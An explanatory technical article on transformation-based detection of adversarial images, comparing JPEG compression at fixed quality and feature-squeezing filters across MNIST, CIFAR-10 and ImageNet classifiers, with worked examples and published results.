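# Detecting adversarial images with one fixed transformation across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

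## How a transformation can reveal an adversarial image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of animal and object. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. Szegedy and colleagues first described such images for deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since developed many attacks and defences.

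Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect adversarial images. A transformation-based detector runs the classifier on both the input image and a compressed, blurred or otherwise simplified copy, and flags the image if the two outputs differ too much. Compression and blurring need no training, so a single transformation at a single setting might work for classifiers of both handwritten digits and photographs. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

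### Classifiers and the attacks on them

The classifiers in these tests are neural networks that compute one raw number, called a logit, per class for each image. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, if the output for cat, dog and horse is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the network labels the image "cat" with 90% confidence.

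Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that a network correctly labelled a panda and shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network labelled the result a gibbon. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

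Low confidence is not a reliable sign that an image is adversarial. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tuned their attacks to produce confident mistakes, and the strongest attacks reached 99.99% confidence on MNIST.

The size of an alteration depends on how it is measured. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe three common measures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. Each attack below keeps one of these measures small.

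- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method (L∞), comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and computes for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Then it moves all of them by the same amount ε in the harmful direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
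- BIM, the basic iterative method (L∞), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, repeats FGSM in small steps and after each step pulls every value back to within ε of the original. PGD, projected gradient descent, normally does the same from a random starting point near the image, as Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, explain. The version that Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, write down starts from the image itself, so it is hardly different from BIM.
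- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (L0), ranks pixels by how far changing them would raise the target class and lower the others. It alters the best candidates strongly and repeats until the label flips or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.
- DeepFool (L2, untargeted) treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat and computes the shortest step across the nearest one. Since the real boundaries curve, it repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes.
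- CW, the Carlini-Wagner attack, has a version for each of the three measures. It searches for the change δ that minimises the size of δ plus c · f(x + δ), where f falls to zero or below once the target class has the largest logit. A search over the constant c keeps the change small, and a further parameter sets how far ahead the target class must be. The price is time. For Xu and colleagues an L2 attack of this kind took about 20 seconds per ImageNet picture, and FGSM took 0.02.

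### Three datasets of very different size

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits in 10 classes, each 28 by 28 pixels with a plain background. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, also in 10 classes. The 2012 edition of ImageNet, which these tests use, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually resize or crop these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels.

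Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks on 100 images from each dataset, and the changes they measured differ greatly between datasets. The CW rows below are for attacks aimed at the next class in the list.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that make up one image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| FGSM: largest change to a value (L∞) | 0.302 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| FGSM: share of attacks that succeeded | 46% | 85% | 99% |
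| CW: Euclidean size of the change (L2) | 2.866 | 0.288 | 0.666 |
| CW: share of pixels altered (L0 version) | 4.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The experimenter chooses the size of an FGSM attack, so the second row partly reflects convention. Even so, FGSM succeeded less than half as often on MNIST as on ImageNet, despite making a change nearly forty times as large. The L2 row needs a correction for image size, because the change is spread over 192 times as many values in an ImageNet picture as in an MNIST digit. After that correction, the typical (root-mean-square) change per value is about 26 of the 256 grey levels on MNIST, 1.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

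Part of the reason is that MNIST digits are nearly black and white. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, each pixel records ink or no ink, and a person can still read the digit after quite large changes. They also show that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε · m · n, so many invisible changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. This formula is at best a rough guide for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

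Each dataset has its own classifier, so any difference in results between datasets is partly a difference between networks. Xu and colleagues used a small seven-layer network for MNIST and larger networks with quite different designs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Mean confidence on clean images was 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on ImageNet.

Using a single fixed transformation is difficult because it has to disrupt an adversarial change of about 26 grey levels on a digit and a change of less than one level on a photograph. In both cases, it also has to leave the classifier's output on clean images nearly unchanged.

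### Classify, transform, classify again

Random noise causes far fewer mistakes than an adversarial change, even when the noise is much larger, so the attack depends on the exact arrangement of many small changes and not only on their size. Blurring, compression or anything else that disturbs this arrangement may undo the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues measured the "destruction rate" of transformations, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after the transformation. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and attacks that changed pixel values by up to 16 on a scale of 255. Blur, noise and JPEG compression (which discards fine detail) reached destruction rates of up to 80–90% against attacks built in many small steps. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM images. No transformation undid every attack, and FGSM images stayed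 adversarial most often.

The pattern was clearer when they printed the pictures and photographed the prints. Among images that had fooled the network confidently, 5% of those made with FGSM returned to the correct label, compared with 60% for BIM and 87.5% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. They attribute this to iterative attacks relying on finer adjustments between pixels, which are easier to disrupt. These results come from one network and one dataset, with about a hundred pictures per setting in the photograph test, but they suggest that FGSM, the crudest of these attacks, may be the hardest to reveal this way.

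A detector does not need the correct label back. It needs the output to move, and it needs the output on clean images to stay put. The procedure is the same in all its versions:

1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep the softmax output p.
2. Apply the transformation to get t(x).
3. Run the classifier on t(x) and keep the output q.
4. Compute a distance between p and q. This is the image's score.
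5. Flag the image as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold.

Xu and colleagues use the L1 distance, |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …, which ranges from 0, for identical outputs, to 2, when each output assigns all its probability to a different class. Kantaros and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p, q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …, which compares probabilities by their ratio and has no upper limit. D(p, q) generally differs from D(q, p), so they compute both and keep the smaller.

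In an invented example, a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse receives three pictures of cats. One is clean, and an attacker has altered the other two so that the classifier labels them "dog". The transformation disrupts only one of the two attacks.

| Image | Output p on x | Output q on t(x) | L1 | Smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.86, 0.10, 0.04) | 0.08 | 0.007 |
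| Adversarial, upset | (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial, stable | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0.03, 0.95, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.013 |

For the upset image, the L1 score is 0.62 + 0.65 + 0.03 = 1.30. The divergence from p to q is 0.08 ln(0.08/0.70) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.25) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.05) ≈ 0.96, and from q to p it is 1.24. With a threshold of 0.5, either distance catches this image, passes the clean one and misses the stable one.

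The two distances can rank images differently. The stable image looks less suspicious than the clean picture by L1 but more suspicious by Kullback-Leibler, because the probability of "cat" tripled from 0.01 to 0.03, and Kullback-Leibler takes ratios into account even when the probabilities are tiny.

### How to judge a detector

The false positive rate is the share of clean images a detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most images a working system receives are clean. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 500 clean images and at most 10 adversarial ones.

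A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. In the cat example, L1 ranks one of the two adversarial images above the clean one, an AUC of 50%, while Kullback-Leibler ranks both above it, an AUC of 100%. The example uses only three made-up images, so it doesn't show which distance is better in general. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would leave it unchanged, although the old threshold would no longer work.

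Figures from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as an adversarial image. Kantaros and colleagues count every image they attacked, even if the attack failed, as well as clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Xu and colleagues leave failed attacks out of their AUC and report detection rates on them separately. This choice matters because FGSM fails on more than half of their MNIST images.

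All the attacks above assume an attacker with full access to the classifier. A static attacker knows only the classifier, while an informed attacker also knows the detector and looks for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score below the threshold. Kantaros and colleagues outline how to do this by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the CW attack minimises. Aldahdooh and colleagues place a third attacker in between, who knows what type of detector is in use but not its details. They also note that Carlini and Wagner, in a 2017 study, broke all ten detectors they examined by writing new loss functions for the purpose. A high detection rate against static attacks therefore doesn't show how well a detector would work against attackers who know more.

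### What "dataset-agnostic" can mean

Kantaros and colleagues call their detector dataset-agnostic, meaning that JPEG compression at one quality setting gives good results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is a narrower claim than the term may suggest. There are three questions to ask about any detector, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

- Does the same transformation, at the same setting, separate clean from adversarial images on each dataset? An AUC for each dataset is enough to answer this.
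- Does the same threshold work on each dataset? The AUC cannot help here. The evidence has to be the false positive rate and the detection rate on one dataset at a threshold that someone fixed on another.
- Does the detector work without any data from the new dataset? That rules out training-set statistics, meaning anything computed from the training images and stored for the detector, such as class averages or the weights of an extra network. It also rules out a small batch of clean images that serves only to set the threshold. The classifier itself has learned from the dataset in any case, so the question concerns what the detector needs on top of it.

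## What JPEG compression at a fixed quality does to small and large images

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, whether the image is an MNIST digit or an ImageNet photograph. A quality setting from 1 to 100 controls how much detail it discards in each block. Kantaros and colleagues use quality 92 for all three datasets in their detector, VisionGuard.

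### From pixels to rounded frequencies

A standard JPEG encoder takes whole pixel values from 0 to 255, so an image with values between 0 and 1 loses any detail finer than one grey level before compression begins.

1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder replaces red, green and blue with a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour-difference values, Cb and Cr. A greyscale image has only Y.
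2. **Chroma subsampling (optional).** Many programs replace each 2 by 2 square of colour-difference values with a single value, because people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour.
3. **Blocks.** The encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
4. **Discrete cosine transform (DCT).** The 64 values f(x, y) of a block become 64 coefficients F(u, v) = ¼ · c(u) · c(v) · Σ f(x, y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16). The sum runs over all x and y from 0 to 7, c(0) is 1/√2 and every other c is 1. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average. The other coefficients measure how strongly the block contains ripples, from one slow wave across the block to a pattern that changes at nearly every pixel.
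5. **Quantisation.** The encoder divides each coefficient by its quantisation step and rounds the result to a whole number.
6. **Reversal.** The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, inverts the transform, adds 128 and converts the colours back.

With a step of 8, for example, the encoder divides a coefficient of 37 by 8 to get about 4.6 and rounds it to 5. The decoder then multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40. The encoder also packs the rounded numbers into a compact file, but this step is lossless, so a detector can skip it.

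### What the quality number means

An annex of the JPEG standard contains an example table with one number T for each of the 64 brightness coefficients. The values run from 10 to 121 and are mostly larger for high frequencies. The widely used library libjpeg scales this table by the quality Q. For Q of 50 or more, the rule is

step = floor(((200 − 2Q) · T + 50) / 100),

with a minimum of 1. T is 16 for the block average and 99 for the highest frequency in both directions. At quality 75 the rule gives (50 · 16 + 50)/100 = 8.5 for the block average, which the library rounds down to 8.

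| Quality | 200 − 2Q | Step for T = 16 | Step for T = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| 92 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| 98 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The quality number sets the size of the quantization steps, not the percentage of information kept. The steps at quality 92 are three to four times as large as those at 98. Below 50, the scaling factor changes from 200 − 2Q to 5000/Q and the steps grow quickly, to 40 and 248 at quality 20. Even quality 100 rounds the coefficients, because every step is 1. Other programs may use other tables, so a quality number is precise only if the software is named.

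### Sixteen blocks or 784

At a fixed quality, JPEG applies the same quantization step to coefficients of a given frequency whatever the image size, whether the image is a digit or a photograph. The number of blocks, however, differs greatly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 28 × 28 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Pixels after padding | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Brightness blocks | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 28 × 28 = 784 |
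| Blocks per colour-difference channel, with subsampling | none | 2 × 2 = 4 | 14 × 14 = 196 |
| Share of the picture in one full block | 8.2% | 6.3% | 0.13% |

JPEG encodes images in 8×8 blocks, so the encoder has to pad a 28×28 MNIST digit to 32×32, usually by repeating the last row and column. Seven of the sixteen blocks then contain some padding. This does little harm to a clean digit because its border is plain background. On an adversarial digit, the padding also copies any altered pixels in that row and column, which gives them extra weight in those blocks' coefficients.

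An object that fills half the width of the picture spans two JPEG blocks in CIFAR-10 and fourteen in ImageNet. A detail two or three pixels wide can be an eye or a wheel in CIFAR-10, but is more likely to be fur or gravel in ImageNet. The same large quantization step for high frequencies can therefore remove part of the object from a CIFAR-10 image and only texture from an ImageNet image. Digits pose a further difficulty because JPEG artifacts are most visible around sharp edges, such as those of lettering.

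The share of pixels next to a boundary between blocks is similar in both kinds of photograph, at 34% in a CIFAR-10 image and 42% in an ImageNet image. But the blocks are larger relative to the object in a CIFAR-10 image. Subsampling increases this difference, because one colour-difference block then covers 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Which alterations survive the rounding

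For a first estimate, suppose that every pixel of a greyscale image moves by the same amount, with an independent coin toss deciding whether each pixel moves up or down. The DCT preserves the sum of squares, so the noise in each coefficient has the same standard deviation as the noise in the pixels. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is about 2.55 grey levels for moves of 0.01 and about 51 for moves of 0.2.

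If the clean coefficient is zero or another exact multiple of the step, rounding removes any noise smaller than half the step. If we assume the noise in a coefficient is normally distributed, we can calculate how often this happens.

| Quality | Half step (T = 16) | ±0.01 removed | ±0.2 removed | Half step (T = 99) | ±0.01 removed | ±0.2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4 | 88% | 6% | 25 | 100% | 38% |
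| 92 | 1.5 | 44% | 2% | 8 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 98 | 0.5 | 16% | 1% | 2 | 57% | 3% |

At quality 92, rounding removes nearly all of the weak noise at the highest frequency but less than half of it in the block average. It removes little of the strong noise at any frequency. The noise is somewhat weaker in colour images. If red, green and blue each change independently by 0.01, the brightness noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 grey levels, and averaging over 2 by 2 squares reduces the colour-difference noise to about 0.8.

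Adversarial changes are not independent noise, though, because the attacker computes them all from the same classifier. Neighbouring pixels can move together, which concentrates the change in a few coefficients. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) works out the worst case. If no pixel moves by more than ε, no coefficient can move by more than 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε rounds the change away, provided that the clean coefficient is a multiple of the step.

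For the FGSM attacks that Xu and colleagues ran, this rule requires steps of about 1,230 on MNIST, 65 on CIFAR-10 and 33 on ImageNet to guarantee that the perturbation is removed. The largest brightness step at quality 92 is 19, and ordinary JPEG files cannot store a step above 255. So quality 92 doesn't guarantee removal on any of the three datasets, and no quality setting does on MNIST. If a detector works at quality 92, it must be because partly disrupting the perturbation is enough to change the classifier's output.

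Rounding also acts on the image and the perturbation together, and clean coefficients are rarely exact multiples of the step. With a step of 8 and a perturbation of 2, a clean coefficient of 9 becomes 11, and both round to 8, so the perturbation disappears. A clean coefficient of 11 becomes 13, but 11 rounds to 8 and 13 rounds to 16, so the perturbation grows from 2 to 8. If the clean values are spread evenly between multiples of 8, the perturbation disappears in three quarters of cases and grows to 8 in the rest, so its average is still 2.

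JPEG compression therefore reliably removes adversarial changes mainly where the clean coefficients are close to zero, which in photographs is at high frequencies. Elsewhere, rounding turns many small shifts into a few large ones. This may still defeat an attack that depends on the exact pattern of changes, but it can also change the predicted class of a clean image.

### JPEG as a cleaning filter

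Before anyone used JPEG at quality 92 to detect adversarial images, several groups used it as a filter to repair them. They compressed every incoming image and gave the classifier only the compressed copy. They measured success by accuracy, so a filter has to restore the correct label, while a detector does not. Damage to clean images lowers a filter's accuracy and raises a detector's false positive rate. These results come from networks from 2018 and earlier.

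In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested JPEG compression at quality 75 on the ImageNet validation images. They used a network called OverFeat, which labelled 58% of the clean images correctly.

| FGSM change, in grey levels | Accuracy on adversarial images | After JPEG at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
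| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression undid much of the smallest attack and little of the others. This fits the worst-case rule, under which steps must be above 16 to guarantee removing a change of one grey level. At quality 75, 43 of the 64 brightness steps are that large. A change of five levels requires steps above 80, and the largest is 61.

Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy under the weakest attack fell from 23% to 7%, so the benefit must come from where JPEG makes its changes. They propose that an adversarial change takes an image out of the set of images that JPEG can produce, and that compression returns it to that set, but they say they don't yet understand the effect. Their accuracy table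 has no figure for clean images after compression.

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) varied JPEG quality from 100 down to 20 on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs resized to 48 by 48 pixels. Increasing compression undid more attacks at first, but then errors began to rise again. On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement against DeepFool came at quality 100, where every quantisation step is 1. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mainly alters the colour-difference channels, which subsampling averages at every quality setting.

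At low quality, accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10 than on the traffic signs, which the paper attributes to CIFAR-10's smaller images. The block comparison above makes that plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The traffic sign images are not much wider, at 48 pixels compared with 32, and the two datasets also differ in content, number of classes and the network used.

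For their best results, they retrained the network on compressed images at each of nine qualities and had the nine resulting networks vote on nine compressed copies of each image, for 81 votes in all. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under FGSM from 29% to 80% and under DeepFool from 27% to 83%, with no loss on clean images. But retraining requires the training data, so the method loses one of JPEG's main advantages.

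#### The best quality depends on the attack

The same group measured the trade-off on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images a year later. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, attacked a network called ResNet-v2 50 without taking the compression into account and recorded its accuracy at each quality. Some of their figures, in per cent:

| JPEG quality | Clean | CW (L2) | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
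|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 75.59 | 10.29 | 9.78 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 74.41 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| 90 | 74.83 | 74.43 | 74.36 | 55.18 | 45.12 |
| 70 | 73.61 | 73.11 | 73.17 | 59.53 | 47.96 |
| 50 | 72.32 | 71.86 | 71.91 | 61.47 | 50.53 |
| 30 | 70.08 | 69.63 | 69.67 | 62.52 | 53.51 |
| 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 67.34 | 62.43 | 55.81 |

The best quality was 100 against DeepFool, 90 against CW, 30 against BIM and 20 against FGSM. The lowest quality tested was 20, so the best value for FGSM may be lower still. Going from quality 100 to 20 gained 11.8 points against FGSM but lost 7.2 points on clean images and about 7 against CW and DeepFool. FGSM was also the hardest attack to undo at every quality, as Kurakin and colleagues had found.

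The recovery from CW and DeepFool at quality 100 is less impressive than it looks because the attacks were fragile. By the paper's own measure, their changes were 20 to 30 times smaller than those of BIM and FGSM. If the size of 4 given for FGSM means grey levels, as it usually does, a typical CW change was less than a fifth of a grey level, and rounding to whole pixel values would remove much of it before JPEG compression. Das and colleagues also ran CW without a safety margin, because larger margins took too much computing time. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image so close to a class boundary that a small disturbance can change the label back.

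The best JPEG quality also varied with the classifier. For FGSM images made by attacking ResNet-v2 50, the best quality was 40 when ResNet-v2 101 classified them and 100 when Inception-v4 did.

Stronger attacks of the same kind also need stronger compression. Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compressed 1,000 ImageNet images to chosen peak signal-to-noise ratios. This ratio measures in decibels how closely the compressed image matches the uncompressed one, so a lower ratio means stronger compression. Against FGSM changes of 5, 10 and 20 grey levels, JPEG worked best at 28, 25 and 23 decibels, with accuracies of 50%, 46% and 36%.

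Aydemir and colleagues mainly tested whether JPEG2000 would do better than JPEG. This later format uses wavelets instead of the DCT and doesn't divide the image into 8 by 8 blocks, so it leaves no block edges. At equal signal-to-noise ratios, JPEG2000 was ahead in nine of sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six. At the strongest compression their tools allowed, JPEG2000 was ahead every time, with 63% compared with JPEG's 48% for the weakest FGSM attack and 51% compared with 23% for BIM. Those JPEG2000 files were about half the size of the JPEG files. They give no accuracy for compressed clean images, so the accuracy lost to such strong compression is unknown. They also didn't test small images, where the absence of blocks might matter most.

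The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a major limitation of compression, which is that strong compression reduces accuracy on clean images while weak compression often fails to remove the perturbation. A filter at one fixed quality will have both problems to some degree.

#### Changing the table instead of the quality

Liu and colleagues argue that JPEG's table is wrong for the purpose. It has small steps for low frequencies because people notice errors there, but when they measured FGSM perturbations on ImageNet, the changes were spread almost evenly over all 64 frequencies. Ordinary JPEG therefore spares much of the attack and discards high-frequency detail that the network uses. With a network called MobileNet, going from quality 100 to 50 cost about 8 points of clean accuracy, and 62% of the FGSM attacks still succeeded. (ResNet-v2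 50 lost fewer than 3 points over the same range in the SHIELD tests, another sign that the cost depends on the network.)

The replacement quantization table has two values: a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies that vary most in clean images, and a step of 30 for the other 49. It was tested in one-pass and two-pass versions. The one-pass version compresses the image once, after the attack. The two-pass version also assumes that the camera compressed the image with this table before the attack, so that every clean coefficient is a multiple of its step.

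Averaged over six attacks, with 100 images for each, MobileNet's accuracy was 3.5% without a defence, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with one pass and 91% with two passes. Accuracy on clean images fell from 69.5% to 68.5%. The gap between one pass and two shows how much it matters that rounding acts on the image and the perturbation together. Against FGSM, the one-pass version reached only 13%. An outside detector is normally closer to the one-pass case, because it has no control over how the camera stored the picture. Most ImageNet photographs were originally JPEG files, but resizing and cropping them for the classifier destroys the original block grid.

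To build the new table, Liu and colleagues chose the 15 frequencies from statistics of clean images and set the steps by trials on ImageNet. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also notes that the method's parameters have to be found by experiment. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would at least have to check whether the same frequencies matter most there.

Another test involved an informed attacker, who runs the compression during the attack and uses an approximation where rounding gives no usable gradient. This test used the one-pass version and the Inception v3 network.

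| Compression | Accuracy under informed attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0% | 74% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 34% | 68% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 45% | 61% |
| New table | 10% | 77% |
| New table, steps doubled | 42% | 76% |
| New table, steps tripled | 60% | 74% |

Quality 75 gave no protection. The new table did better for the same loss of clean accuracy, but it needed much larger steps than its designers had chosen for uninformed attackers.

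### The same quality on different networks

A more recent experiment shows how much the effect of one quality setting depends on the network under attack. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. For each target, they computed a PGD attack on the other six networks and tested the altered images on the target. They measured the damage as the percentage drop in the target's AUC. In an additional test, they compressed the attacked images at quality 75 before classification.

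Three of the seven networks build on CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. The other four are convolutional networks, the type that nearly all the studies above used. The table gives the lowest and highest damage in each family.

| Largest change to a pixel value | CLIP-based, no JPEG | CLIP-based, quality 75 | Convolutional, no JPEG | Convolutional, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
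| 8/255 | 75–94% | 21–49% | 48–73% | 48–55% |
| 16/255 | 87–98% | 45–67% | 55–87% | 56–83% |
| 32/255 | 89–99% | 65–85% | 62–96% | 59–93% |

At 16/255, compression reduced the average damage by 37 points for the CLIP-based networks and by 2 points for the convolutional ones. For one convolutional network, the damage rose from 54.7% to 55.6%. JPEG itself may have caused part of the remaining damage, because Eddoubi and colleagues compare every result with the AUC on uncompressed clean images. The attacks were also not designed to survive compression.

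These networks have only two classes, and the test used compression to repair images rather than detect attacks, so the percentages don't apply to MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifiers. But with the same source images and quality setting for all seven targets, compression helped one family far more than the other. A quality setting that works with one classifier may therefore need retesting with another, even on the same dataset.

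## Feature squeezing: the same filters on three datasets

Feature squeezing, the detector that Xu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, uses three kinds of filter. One rounds pixel values, which is a cruder kind of quantisation than JPEG's rounding of frequency components. Xu and colleagues tried the filters on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and gave a detection rate and a threshold for each one, so their results show which filters carried over from one dataset to another.

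The name "feature squeezing" reflects their view of why adversarial examples exist. Image formats can represent far more pictures than a classifier needs to tell apart, and an attacker can exploit the surplus. A filter that turns many similar images into the same image squeezes out some of that surplus.

### Three filters and one score

Bit-depth reduction reduces the number of values each pixel can take. An ordinary image file uses 8 bits, or 256 levels, for each grey or colour value. To keep i bits, the filter takes the value scaled to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, everything below 0.5 becomes black and the rest becomes white. With four bits, 16 levels remain, spaced 17 of the original levels apart.

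Median smoothing slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2 by 2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues keep the larger. If a single white pixel sits in a black area, the four values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the filter returns 0 and removes the white pixel. This makes the filter well suited to countering L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

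Non-local means takes the patch around a pixel, searches a larger area for similar patches and averages them. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while edges remain. Xu and colleagues write the filter's settings as three numbers, so "11-3-4" means a search area of 11 by 11 pixels, patches of 3 by 3 pixels and a filter strength of 4. They did not use this filter on MNIST because similar patches are hard to find in a digit.

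Each filter gives an L1 score. A detector with several filters uses the largest score, because different filters suit different attacks and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. The drawback is that a clean image also gets the score of whichever filter damages it most.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceed.

*Feature Squeezing* advises against using a single filter to clean images without comparing the classifier's outputs before and after filtering. An attacker who knows about the one-bit filter could draw a picture in the values 0.49 and 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but the filter would turn it into any black-and-white image the attacker wanted. The comparison would expose this trick because the classifier would give very different outputs for the two images.

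### A hundred images per attack

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 test or validation images that the network classified correctly and attacked each one in up to eleven ways. They ran FGSM, BIM and DeepFool once each. They ran JSMA and the three versions of CW twice, targeting first the next class in the list and then the class with the lowest predicted probability. They dropped DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, leaving ten attacks, and JSMA on ImageNet because it needed more memory than their computer had, leaving nine.

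They added an equal number of clean images, set the thresholds on one half of the collection and measured detection on the other. Each attack's detection rate is therefore based on about 50 images, so a single image can change it by about two percentage points. FGSM on MNIST has about half as many images because most of those attacks failed. The rates below count only successful attacks and assume a static attacker.

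Each dataset also had its own network, with a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet.

### One bit suits digits and ruins photographs

The table gives the detection rate of each single filter over all attacks, with the threshold in brackets. The rates are comparable because every threshold was chosen to target a 5% false positive rate.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
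| 1 bit | 90.3% (0.0005) | 1.3% (1.9997) | 8.3% (1.9942) |
| 2 bits | 65.6% (0.0002) | 2.2% (1.9967) | 29.3% (1.9512) |
| 3 bits | – | 40.9% (1.7822) | 75.1% (1.4417) |
| 4 bits | – | 44.6% (0.7930) | 66.4% (0.7996) |
| 5 bits | – | 30.9% (0.3301) | 60.6% (0.3528) |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 86.8% (0.0029) | 83.6% (1.1296) | 81.6% (1.1472) |
| Median, 3 by 3 | 78.1% (0.0390) | 48.6% (1.9431) | 74.9% (1.6615) |
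| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | – | 55.1% (0.7537) | 74.7% (1.0387) |

One-bit reduction was the best single filter on MNIST and the worst on both sets of photographs. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, and a change of 0.30 doesn't alter the rounded value of any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. The filter therefore removes most of the attack and very little of the digit. Accuracy on clean digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%, while accuracy on images from the L∞ version of CW rose from 0% to 100%.

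The one-bit filter also did well against larger changes. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, an ordinary network with the filter kept 87.60% accuracy, while a network trained on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3 fell to 14.84%.

On MNIST, increasing the bit depth from one to two reduced detection of BIM from 97.9% to 6.4%. With two bits, the possible pixel values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a black pixel that an attacker has raised by 0.30 rounds to 1/3 instead of back to 0.

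L0 attacks evade the one-bit filter more easily because they can turn a black pixel white. On MNIST, the filter never restored the correct label for images made with the L0 version of CW, but it still detected about 56% of them. The detection threshold is 0.0005, so even a tiny change in the classifier's output is enough to flag an image as adversarial.

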